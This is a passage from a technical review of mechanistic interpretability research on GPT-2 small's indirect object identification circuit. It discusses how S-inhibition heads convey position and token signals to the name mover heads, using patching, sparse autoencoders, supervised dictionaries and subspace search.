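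*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) supports the idea of narrow channels with a method that starts from individual prompts. Wherever a head attends strongly from one token to another, the method uses singular vectors to trace the signal responsible back to the heads that wrote it. Across 256 IOI prompts, changing these signals directly affected the later heads. The effect on the model's final performance was less simple, because processing further downstream sometimes had a noticeable effect of its own.

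### A missing channel and an idle one

Merullo and colleagues looked for one channel for each type of composition, but found none for key composition. They tested the previous-token head 4.11 with the induction head 5.5, and no component stood out, even though path patching shows that 4.11 affects the answer through the induction heads' keys.

The amount of information in the message may explain the difference. Head 5.5 has to distinguish "went", which follows "John", from "and", which follows "Mary", so 4.11 has to convey which name came before. Telling the many possible names apart probably takes many directions, while a signal to avoid one of two earlier names can fit into a single direction. If this is right, the method is good at finding channels that use few directions and would miss one that uses many, however important. Merullo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

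Even a very strong connection in the weights can matter little for a particular task. Component 8.3.0 of head 8.3 has a higher composition score with head 9.9 than any component of any other head, but 8.3 is not one of the circuit's 26 heads, and removing 8.3.0 lowered the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to serve a different purpose. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suit the verb and about 5% to nouns that don't.

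### Why the heads attend to the second "John"

None of this explains what makes an S-inhibition head attend to S2. Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of these heads among the parts of the circuit they do not understand.

"Interpretability in the Wild" found no significant effect from patching the routes into the S-inhibition heads' queries. However, the three-name prompts used for patching also end in "to", so patching would leave the query unchanged if it depended only on the last word. The query could then be the same in every IOI prompt, with the difference between names coming from the keys.

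Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about head 8.6 in their September 2026 preprint, using Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), the weight decomposition they had applied to heads 3.0 and 5.5. In the Mary and John sentence, two components contributed strongly to 8.6's attention from "to" to the second "John". One is in the query matrix and is active on prepositions. The other is in the key matrix and is active on names and pronouns, and they report that it responds more strongly when these have occurred before. Deleting both components from the weights substantially reduced this attention.

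On this account, head 8.6 attends to S2 because a query from a preposition matches a key from a repeated name. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that when they inserted a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

The explanation depends on the preference for repeated names, because a key active on any name would also match at "Mary" and the first "John". Cao and colleagues tested for this preference with sequences that mixed names with common nouns, and with short handwritten passages. They measured how much more strongly a component responds to a repeated name than to a new one, and subtracted the same difference for nouns. A component of head 8.6's value matrix scored high on both kinds of text.

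The key component has the same index as this value component, and in ASPD the two are active on exactly the same tokens. But they can respond with different strengths, because each matrix has its own reading direction. The probe of the value component therefore makes it plausible that the key component has the same preference, but doesn't establish it.

Cao and colleagues recomputed 8.6's attention pattern after deleting the two components and reported how the pattern changed. This shows what the head's attention depends on in this sentence, but not how much the model's preference for "Mary" would weaken.

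### From the detectors to the name movers

Cao and colleagues also traced connections into and out of head 8.6. For a component $c_1$ in an earlier head and a component $c_2$ in a later one, they calculated

$$\text{contribution}(c_1 \to c_2) = e_{c_1}\, \langle u_{c_1}, v_{c_2} \rangle\, g_{c_2}$$

Here $e_{c_1}$ is how strongly the earlier component is active on the prompt, and $u_{c_1}$ is the direction it writes. The later component reads the direction $v_{c_2}$, and $g_{c_2}$ is 1 if that component is active and 0 if not. Merullo and colleagues' composition score uses only the weights, so it is the same whether or not a connection is in use on a given prompt. This measure includes the components' activity on the prompt, but leaves out the layer normalisation between the two heads, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a simplification.

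Upstream, Cao and colleagues found links from both routes into S2. In head 3.0, the relevant output component is active on repeated names and tokens. In tests on artificial text, it ranked first for repeated tokens and second for repeated names among that head's output components. In head 5.5, the relevant component behaves like induction on repeated random sequences. At the second "John", both components contributed strongly to two components of 8.6's value matrix, ranking between first and fourth among the components of their own heads. These rankings only compare outputs of the same head, so they don't show how much of 8.6's input comes from 3.0 or 5.5 rather than from other heads.

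Cao and colleagues say that the key component of 8.6 receives the same two signals. This claim is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that 3.0 slightly hurts performance through the S-inhibition heads' keys. 3.0 could still contribute strongly to the keys, but that contribution would not necessarily improve the answer.

The main links from 8.6 to later heads come from three components that it writes at "to". Based on when these components are active and what they promote, Cao and colleagues describe the first as suppressing certain names, the second as promoting male pronouns, and the third as predicting that a name comes next. All three contribute to important query components in the name mover 9.6 and the negative name mover 11.10. So 8.6 appears to send the same information to the heads that raise the logit of "Mary" and to those that lower it.

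Another output component of 8.6 promotes female pronouns. Its effect on the logit difference, estimated from gradients, is larger than that of the head's other output components, yet it contributes little to the queries of 9.6 or 11.10. Cao and colleagues did not investigate why. It might act on the logits directly, which would fit the direct effect that Wang and colleagues saw after removing the name movers.

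These links all come from one sentence about Mary and John, whose names differ in gender. A component that favours female pronouns can distinguish "Mary" from "John" without any information about which name was repeated. It would not help choose between two women's names, and Wang and colleagues drew names at random from a mixed-gender list. The gendered components may therefore reflect this one sentence more than how the circuit usually works.

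Cao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Some of their components are too broad, and they found none in head 9.6 that represents "Mary" specifically. Many components look alike but only a few matter, and Cao and colleagues can't say whether the decomposition has split one mechanism into several or whether the components differ in ways they have missed. They also did not run the three-name prompts, which would help separate components that respond to repetition from those that respond to any name.

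Their labels for what head 8.6 writes concern names, pronouns and gender, not position. Yet when Wang and colleagues altered the S-inhibition heads' output, information about the position of the first "John" affected the answer more than information about the name.

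## Does the message say where the repeated name stood, or which name it was?

The S-inhibition heads read at the second "John" (S2) and write at "to" (END), where their output turns the name movers' attention away from "John". The output could carry a position signal, which lowers attention to the place where the repeated name first stood, whichever name is there, or a token signal, which lowers attention to "John" wherever it appears. In an ordinary IOI sentence, the two signals have the same effect because both lower attention to the first "John" (S1).

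The two hypotheses predict different results if we replace the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on another sentence. Suppose we run GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence, and the replacement comes from a sentence with other names in the same places. A pure position signal would still steer attention away from the first "John", so the logit difference shouldn't change. A pure token signal would refer to a name that isn't in the sentence, so most of the preference for "Mary" should disappear. Now suppose the other sentence keeps John as the subject but swaps the places of the first two names. A pure token signal wouldn't change the answer, but a pure position signal would steer attention away from "Mary", so the model should prefer "John".

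### Six source sentences

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment with three changes to the original prompt:

- The random name flip replaces both names with random ones and keeps the pattern of repetition. The position signal stays the same, and the token signal becomes unrelated to Mary or John.
- The IO↔S1 flip swaps the first two names. John is still the repeated name, but he now comes first, so only the position signal is inverted.
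- The IO←S2 replacement makes Mary the one who gives the drink. The repeated name is now "Mary", and it first stood where "Mary" stands, so both signals are inverted.

Combining these changes gives six conditions. For each, they recorded the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads on the changed sentence and inserted them while the model processed the original. They then let everything downstream run as usual. Path patching would have frozen some of the later heads, but the backup and negative name movers respond to what earlier name movers do.

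The table lists the names in each source sentence in order, with Anna and Tom as the random names. The model's input always has the names "Mary, John, John", and the score is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many prompts.

| Names in the source sentence | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | original | original | 3.55 |
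| Anna, Tom, Tom | original | random | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Tom, Anna, Tom | inverted | random | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

Random names lower the logit difference by 1.10, so the message can't be only a position signal. Swapping the places reverses the model's preference, so it can't be only a token signal either.

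The position signal outweighs the token signal in both conditions where they conflict. With the source "John, Mary, Mary", the token signal counts against "Mary" and the position signal against the first "John", and the model prefers "Mary" by 1.77. With "John, Mary, John", each signal counts against the other name, and the model prefers "John" by 0.99.

When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it. Wang and colleagues report that the two signals together account for all of the average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1. But the experiment compares only two name orders, so it doesn't show whether "position" is a token number, a distance or a rank among the names.

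### Adding the two effects

The position signal matters about equally whatever the token signal is. Inverting it lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on whether the token signal is original, random or inverted. Inverting the token signal costs 1.78 with the original position and 2.17 with the inverted one. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the results as a sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

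Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for an inverted one. The following comparison was recalculated from the published figures and doesn't appear in the paper.

| Position, token | Formula | Measured | Measured minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 | 0.25 |
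| 1, 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| 1, −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 0.45 |
| −1, 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 | 0.33 |
| −1, 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 | 0.35 |
| −1, −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 | 0.14 |

All six residuals are positive, and their average of 0.28 is nearly 8% of the baseline, slightly more than the 7% mean error that Wang and colleagues give. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula reduces the average absolute error to 0.10. The other two coefficients stay the same because the six conditions are balanced.

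The constant means the model slightly favors "Mary" even when the two signals cancel out. This is unsurprising, since the experiment replaced the output of only four heads and every other component still received information from the original sentence.

The position coefficient is about 2.3 times the token coefficient. Both coefficients measure effects on the answer, so they are weak evidence of how much position and token information the S-inhibition heads write. The heads could write the name very clearly, but in directions that the name movers hardly read.

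### Where the two signals come from

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads, they reproduced at least 88% of the drop seen at the S-inhibition heads. If that drop is the 4.54 in the table, these earlier heads account for at least 4.0 of it.

When the names were different but in the same places, the figure was under 8%, though it isn't clear which drop this is a percentage of. Random names in the S-inhibition output caused a drop of 1.10, which is the token effect, and 8% of that is 0.09. If the percentage instead refers to the 4.54 drop for position, 8% is 0.36, or about a third of the token effect. Either way, at least two thirds of the token signal must reach the S-inhibition heads by another route.

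Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the position signal, but they don't propose an origin for the token signal. The most likely source of the token signal is the embedding of the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads can read at S2 without using the output of any earlier head. One could test this by patching only the route from the embedding at S2 (with or without the early MLPs) into the values of the S-inhibition heads.

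If this is right, the token signal requires only a simple mechanism. The S-inhibition heads would copy the name at whichever position they attend to, and the repetition would affect this signal only by drawing their attention to S2. The position signal requires a more complex mechanism, because the embedding of the second "John" doesn't indicate where the first one stood.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda provide some evidence about what the earlier heads write in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads of the circuit and matched the resulting features to properties of the prompt:

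- In the first-layer duplicate-token heads, the interpretable features were almost exclusively about the identity of the repeated name.
- Head 3.0, the duplicate-token head in the fourth layer, also had features for position.
- Induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 had features that were active when IO came first.
- Features in 6.9 indicated which name came second.

So the first-layer heads do write the name, even though patching suggests that the answer hardly depends on their copy. The lack of position features there is weaker evidence that these heads don't write position. The approximation for a first-layer head contains a full token embedding but only a small difference between two position embeddings, and an autoencoder can miss the smaller of two signals. Makelov and colleagues found this problem elsewhere in the same circuit.

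### Editing one property at a time

The patching experiment replaces the whole output of four heads, so anything else that differs between the two sentences comes along with it. Makelov and colleagues made much smaller changes. They described each prompt by three properties: the IO name, the S name and Pos, which records whether IO or S comes first. For each value of each property, they calculated one vector:

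$$u_{\text{value}} = \text{mean activation over prompts with that value} - \text{mean activation over all prompts}$$

For the Mary and John sentence, an activation is then approximately the overall mean plus a vector for "IO is Mary", one for "S is John" and one for "IO comes first". Replacing John with Tom as the subject takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{S = John}} + u_{\text{S = Tom}}$$

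They call such a set of vectors a supervised dictionary because a person chooses the properties in advance. They used 20,000 prompts to calculate dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, and another 5,000 to check them. If an activation contains no linear information about a property, that property's vectors shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

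If the account by Wang and colleagues is right, changing S or Pos in the outputs of the duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads should lower the logit difference, and changing IO there should have no effect. In the outputs of the name movers, changing IO should change the predicted name, while changing S or Pos should have little effect. Changing S or Pos in both the queries and the keys of the name movers should do little harm, because the altered query still matches the altered key.

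Makelov and colleagues compared each edit with a full replacement, which used activations from a real prompt that differed only in the edited property. For every group of heads they tested, the model predicted the same word after both interventions in more than 80% of cases. Three vectors per activation therefore capture most of what these heads contribute to the answer.

The result is less informative for the S name. Changing S seldom changed the model's prediction, so leaving the activations alone often agreed with the full replacement almost as well. Similarly, in the six-condition table, inverting only the token signal weakens the preference for "Mary" but leaves it positive on average.

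Position and name are largely separate additions to the stream. The linear formula leaves this open, because the heads could represent "John, in second place" as a single unit, with a different position vector for every name. To allow for this, Makelov and colleagues used dictionaries that gave each combination of name and place its own vector. The reconstructions hardly changed, and the difference between the vectors for first and second place pointed in a similar direction for different names.

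A dictionary based on the first, second and third names in the sentence worked badly. This makes sense, because a sum of separate vectors for the three names can't express whether the third name matches the first or the second. The stream seems to contain the result of that comparison. Makelov and colleagues also tried adding vectors for the gender usually associated with each name, but this did not help further.

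### One name mover depends almost entirely on position

The name movers don't all use the two signals in the same way. With queries and keys written as sums of dictionary vectors, the attention score also becomes a sum. If $v_i$ are the vectors in the query at "to" and $w_j$ are those in the key at an earlier name, the score is

$$\frac{q^{\top}k}{\sqrt{64}} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i,j} v_i^{\top} w_j$$

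Each term shows how much one property in the query and one in the key together raise or lower attention. "Mary" and the first "John" come before the repetition, so their keys can only encode which name is there and whether it is the first or second name. A token signal in the query can match the name itself, and a position signal can match its place in the order.

Makelov and colleagues found that most of the terms were close to zero in head 10.0. The exceptions were three interactions: between the S name in the query and in the key at S1, between Pos in the query and in the keys at both names, and a negative one between the IO name in the query and in the key at IO. Head 10.0 therefore attends less to both "John" and "Mary" because of which names they are. These two effects largely cancel out, so the head effectively uses only position to tell the names apart. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 had no such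 effect against the IO name.

The information about "Mary" in 10.0's query comes from 9.6 and 9.9. These two name movers are one layer earlier, so they have already written "Mary" at "to" when 10.0 forms its query. The S-inhibition heads contribute S and Pos to the query, but no significant information about IO. One possible explanation is that 10.0 avoids any name already present in the stream at "to", regardless of which head put it there.

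Removing either the IO or the S information from 10.0's queries changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so both affect the output. The token coefficient may be so small partly because the token signal does little to separate the names in 10.0, which is one of the three name movers.

The same queries show how an unsupervised method can miss a signal that matters. Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on them with a wide range of settings and up to 8,192 features. The autoencoders often learned a feature for every IO name, but never for more than 22 of the S names. The IO vectors were only slightly longer than the S vectors, yet shrinking them led the autoencoders to learn features for more of the S names. Something similar might explain why Cao and colleagues' component labels for head 8.6 don't mention position, although their method works differently.

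### Do different heads carry the two signals?

A benchmark for interpretability methods, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), treats position and token as separate causal variables. Its creators first repeated the patching experiment on their own prompts, without the random-name conditions, and fitted a new formula:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.048 + 2.005\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

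Position again has the larger effect, now by a factor of 2.6. The constant is much smaller than 0.28. Leaving out random names doesn't explain the difference, because the four remaining conditions in the 2022 table still give a constant of 0.29, with coefficients of 2.37 and 0.99. The slight lean towards "Mary" probably depends on the set of prompts.

Mueller and colleagues then looked for the two variables inside the S-inhibition heads. They took the output of some of the heads from a changed sentence, and checked whether the logit difference matched the formula's prediction for changing only position or only the token. Their score is the mean squared error, so lower is better. They tried every combination of one, two or three heads, and these are some of the results:

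| Heads replaced | Error for position | Error for token |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 12.03 | 4.07 |
| 7.9 | 7.90 | 2.80 |
| 8.6 | 5.81 | 4.21 |
| 8.10 | 7.28 | 2.82 |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 2.45 | 6.83 |
| 7.3, 8.6, 8.10 | 2.52 | 8.08 |
| 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 2.90 | 10.20 |

They assign position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token to 8.10, but the figures don't support such a clean division. Head 7.9 alone does as well on the token as 8.10. Head 8.10 alone does better on position than 7.3 or 7.9, and replacing 7.9 with 8.10 in the best group of three hardly changes the error. The position signal is clearly spread over several heads, which fits the earlier finding that the four heads' contributions are nearly additive.

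A low token error for a single head may not mean that the head carries the token signal. According to the formula, inverting the token signal should lower the logit difference by only 1.54, compared with 4.01 for position. Replacing one head changes the output fairly little, so the result can't be very far from that target even if the head carries no token signal. Replacing three heads gives much larger token errors, from 6.79 to 10.20, presumably because it also transfers so much position information.

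Mueller and colleagues got better results by looking for directions within the heads. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to replace so that the model's output matches the prediction. The error for the token fell from 2.82 to 2.08, and the error for position was 2.20. The two signals can therefore be separated more cleanly by direction than by head, which agrees with the results from the supervised dictionaries.

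Even the smallest of these errors means that the formula is typically off by about 1.4 or 1.5 in the logit difference of a single prompt. Part of this error is unavoidable because the formula gives only four possible values, while the logit difference also varies with the names and the wording. The formula describes the average effect of the two signals well, but it predicts the logit difference for any one sentence only roughly.

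A better separation may require directions that change with context. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the same benchmark, methods with non-linear functions were substantially better at locating causal variables. That result is for the competition's variable-finding track in general, so the gain for position and token in GPT-2 small could be larger or smaller.

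## What does "position" mean in the position signal?

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the position signal concerns where the first "John" (S1) stood. There are at least four ways to describe that place:

- Absolute position: it is token 3, counting from zero.
- Distance: it is six tokens before the second "John" (S2).
- Rank: it is the second of the two names.
- Side of "and": it comes after "and".

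Swapping the first two names changes all four descriptions of John's position. John is then token 1, eight tokens before S2, the first name, and the name before "and". Since all 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used join the names with "and", their experiment with six source sentences couldn't show which of the four the position signal carries.

Patching from a source sentence that changes only some of these properties can distinguish them. If the signal depends only on a property that stays the same, the model should still prefer "Mary". The table shows how four changes affect each property.

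| Change to the source sentence | Absolute position | Distance | Rank | Side of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer opening, with S1 and S2 equally far apart | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Longer opening, and extra words between S1 and S2 | Changed | Changed | Same | Same |
| "Alongside" instead of "and" | Same | Same | Same | Lost |
| A third name: "When Mary, John and Paul went to the store, John" | Same | Changed | Same | Reversed |

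### Longer openings

Wang and colleagues tested the first of these changes by patching in the output of the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer openings and the usual distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after.

This rules out absolute position. If the opening were five tokens longer, an absolute signal would point to token 8, which is the comma in the original prompt. The position signal, which contributes about 2.3 according to the formula from the six-sentence experiment, would then be useless. But the test leaves distance, rank and the side of "and" unchanged, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

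Wang and colleagues expected most of the position information to concern the distance between S1 and S2. Olsson and colleagues had already seen heads use position information this way to calculate where to attend. However, Wang and colleagues said they had no complete answer and called the question one of the most interesting for future work.

Distance is also an awkward signal for this task because the same distance can occur with either name order. The two Johns are nine tokens apart in "Then, Mary and John were thinking about going to the store. John" and also in "While John and Mary were working at the store, John", where John comes before Mary. A later head would therefore need more than the distance to determine which name to avoid.

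### Features that depend on "and"

Kissane and colleagues used the sparse autoencoders they had trained on GPT-2 small's attention layers to look for the signal. They began with layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5, and set one feature at a time to zero at S2. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. The same three stood out when the researchers patched only the paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads.

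All three features are active on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". One matters mainly in ABBA prompts and is active when the earlier copy of the token followed "and". The other two matter in BABA prompts and are active when the earlier copy preceded "and".

Kissane and colleagues found similar features in layers 3 and 6, again by removing features and seeing which ones mattered. The layer 3 feature is active on a token whose earlier copy followed "and" or "or", and it isn't specific to names. One of its strongest activations is on "extension" after an earlier "and extensions". Kissane and colleagues also cite parallel work by Ge and colleagues that found "and"-related features on the same task.

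The layers in which these features appear make sense because heads can't attend to later tokens. The residual stream at the first "John" can contain the fact that "and" came before it, but not that "and" came after it. A duplicate-token head such as 3.0 attends to S1, so it can pass on only that "and" came before the name. Induction heads attend to the token after S1, which is "and" in a BABA sentence. That would explain why the features for names that preceded "and" appeared only in layers 5 and 6, where the induction heads are.

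### Is it really "and", or just the second name?

Feature labels rest on human judgment, so Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without the autoencoders. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from another prompt, and measured

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{LD_{\text{replaced}} - LD_{\text{zero}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{zero}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the average logit difference, and $LD_{\text{zero}}$ is its value when both outputs are set to zero. The other prompt had different names, filler text such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and more filler between S1 and S2. It shared almost nothing with the original except the order of the names around "and". The replacement still recovered 93% of the logit difference.

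This is strong evidence that the signal encodes neither distance nor absolute position. It doesn't show whether the signal encodes a name's rank or which side of "and" the name is on, because a name that followed "and" in these prompts was still the second name.

Their other experiment does bear on that question. They changed only "and" to "alongside", which keeps absolute position, distance and rank the same. If the signal were simply "the second name", recovery should have been close to 100%, but it was about 43%. They repeated the test with other replacements:

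| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends only on whether the name came before or after "and". The results rule out a count of names that ignores the words between them, but their conclusion is slightly too strong. "Plus", which is probably the closest of the six words to "and" in meaning, recovers more than twice as much as "including", so the heads may respond to something broader than the word "and", such as two names joined as equals. The layer 3 feature, which accepts "or" as well as "and", also suggests this.

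The heads might also depend on "and" to identify which name is second. "When Mary including John went to the store" is odd English, and a head that detects lists by their conjunctions might not detect one there. Replacing "and" would then damage a rank signal too.

The percentages are hard to interpret as shares of the position signal, because setting the outputs of all 24 heads in layers 5 and 6 to zero at S2 removes much more than information about position. Some of the 43% may come from information unrelated to where "John" appeared.

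A sentence listing three names would be a cleaner test, and it would still be ordinary English. In "When Mary, John and Paul went to the store, John", John is still the second name but comes before "and". If the signal depends on the side of "and", output from this sentence should steer the name movers away from "Mary" in the original prompt. They should still avoid "John" if it depends on the order of the names. Neither of Kissane and colleagues' experiments included such a list.

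### How the name movers use the signal

The first name comes before "and", so its key in the name movers can't encode that "and" follows, while the second name's key can encode that "and" came before. A signal about "and" should therefore work mainly by raising or lowering attention to the second name.

Kissane and colleagues found this pattern when they followed one path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. The path's contribution to 9.9's attention score for the second name is, leaving out scale factors,

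$$x_{\text{attn}}\; W_{OV}^{8.6}\; W_{QK}^{9.9}\; x_{\text{resid}}^{\top}$$

where $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the output of attention layer 5 at S2 and $x_{\text{resid}}$ is the stream at the second name. They wrote both vectors as sums of autoencoder features, so the score became a sum over pairs of features. Just eight pairs explained 62% of the variance across 100 prompts, while terms involving reconstruction errors explained about 15%. On the query side were four features for repeated names that had preceded or followed "and", including the three found by removing features. On the key side were two features that both seem to be active on names after "and".

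In ABBA prompts, these pairs lower attention to the second name, which is the repeated one. In BABA prompts, they raise attention to the second name, which is IO, the right answer. "S-inhibition" is therefore only half accurate as a name for what head 8.6 does on this path.

The analysis covers one path and only the score for the second name, so it doesn't show whether other heads or the keys at the first name work differently. Kissane and colleagues also couldn't follow the features through the S-inhibition heads, because their autoencoders for layers 7 and 8 reconstructed the outputs too poorly.

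### Steering with a single component

Merullo and colleagues controlled the signal directly. They took component 8.10.1, which their weight analysis had linked to 9.9, and replaced the whole output of head 8.10 at "to" with a multiple of the one direction that this component writes:

$$h_{8.10} = \alpha\, v$$

They tried a range of values for $\alpha$ on 100 prompts with IO first and 100 with S first. Head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence at one end of the range and the second name at the other. Since $\alpha\,v$ contains nothing from the prompt, head 8.10 can't have passed on either name. Random heads didn't have this effect, nor did 8.3.0, a component that is strongly connected to 9.9 but has a different function.

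So the sign of a single number is enough to determine which of two places head 9.9 avoids. The experiment shows how 9.9 responds to the signal, but it can't show what the signal means, because the names were still on either side of "and".

### Lists of more than two items

A signal that depends on which side of "and" a name is on has only two values, which is enough for two names. To test whether the same channel can carry more values, Merullo and colleagues created a "laundry list" task. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, such as a pencil, a cup and a banana, then repeats all but one of them in a new order. The model has to supply the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

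With more than two objects, scaling a single component could move 9.9's attention to the first or last object, but it barely distinguished between the objects in the middle. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three components together, one from each S-inhibition head except 7.3. They tried 21 values for each component, or 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object 9.9 attended to most.

Each place in the list had its own region of the three-dimensional space. Each added object got a new wedge between the regions for the first and last objects. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

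They then used this map to improve the model's answers by setting the three components to values from the region for the right object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This method requires knowing the right object's position in advance, so the results show how well head 9.9 can perform with a better signal than the S-inhibition heads normally provide.

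The result is evidence against the "and" account, at least as a full description of what the channel can express. Head 9.9 can distinguish several positions in a list, and a single "and" only divides the list in two, so the head's keys must contain more detailed information about order than whether a word came after "and".

The two findings are compatible because Kissane and colleagues studied what the earlier heads write about a repeated name, while Merullo and colleagues studied what a name mover can respond to. In an IOI sentence, the earlier heads could use "and" as a cue to choose between two settings, even though the channel allows for more.

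The list experiment does not establish that the channel represents rank, either. Later items in a list also appear later in the text, so the wedges could reflect token positions. Lists with extra words between the items would help distinguish the two.

### One direction for name order

If the signal needs only two values in an IOI sentence, a single direction in the residual stream could carry it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for such a direction at the token "to", just after layer 8, the last layer with S-inhibition heads.

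They found one candidate by taking the gradient of the difference between the three name movers' attention scores for the two names. This gives the direction in which a small change to the stream would most shift the heads' attention from one name to the other. They found another with distributed alignment search, the optimisation method that the MIB benchmark later applied to the S-inhibition heads. They used it to look for a direction along which patching would make the model answer as if the first two names were in the same order as in the other prompt.

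To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, they changed the activation on prompt $B$ so that its projection on $v$ matched that of prompt $A$:

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + \left(v^{\top}a_A - v^{\top}a_B\right)v$$

The two prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. The table gives the average drop in the logit difference as a share of its original value, and how often the model came to prefer the wrong name. A drop of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

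| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction from the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

One direction in the 768-dimensional stream therefore has at least as much effect as the whole stream. The two methods find similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions. The direction from the search has 91% of its length in the subspace that the name movers' queries read, compared with about 50% for a random vector. The direction from the search also worked on a test set with new names, places, objects and templates.

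Makelov and colleagues report that the S-inhibition heads write along this direction, as the circuit account predicts. ABBA and BABA prompts also separate clearly along it. This is some further evidence that the signal doesn't encode distance, because a distance signal should vary with template length, making the two orders overlap. But Makelov and colleagues' example sentences also join the names with "and", so the direction could encode either a name's rank or which side of "and" it is on.

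### A direction that works but may not be used

The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had seen no significant contribution to the task there, but Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in its hidden layer, which has 3,072 entries, using the same search, and patched it in the same way.

| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
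|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Replacing this MLP's whole hidden layer slightly helps the model, but replacing one direction inside that layer removes almost half of the logit difference. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the MLP stores the order of the names.

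Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to explain how this can happen. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the middle value plus the last one, which equals $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but never affects the output. The middle value would affect the output if it changed, but because it is always zero, the output comes entirely from the last value.

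Now suppose the network runs on $x$, and we patch from a run on $x'$ along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values become

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\; \frac{x'-x}{2},\; x\right)$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. The patch has changed the output exactly as if it had replaced the input, although it never touched the value that normally carries the information. It used the variation in the first value to switch on the middle one.

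The output matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 hidden entries to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. A large part of the layer 8 direction lies in these disconnected dimensions, and the activation along that part differs strongly between the two name orders. The activation along the rest normally differs much less, but changing it can steer the name movers. Patching along the whole direction therefore makes the MLP write a strong position signal that it doesn't normally write. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part, most of the effect disappeared.

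The direction in the residual stream passes the same test. Removing the part that the name movers' queries don't read only reduces its effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. The residual stream is also a safer place to look for a direction, because everything that earlier components write at "to" passes through it. Makelov and colleagues recommend using such bottlenecks and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

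The same concern applies to the components that Merullo and colleagues scaled, but their effect is unlikely to come from a disconnected part, because head 9.9's QK circuit reads them strongly.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion", but acknowledge that the label is open to dispute. The MLP might contain two position signals that normally cancel, and patching one of them would then reveal a real signal. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also expect such directions in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

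A deeper difficulty is that the distinction depends on how one divides the network. In the tiny example, rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer turns the supposedly illusory direction into the one that carries the information. Makelov and colleagues point this out, but reply that in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. They regard the boundaries between components as meaningful because heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

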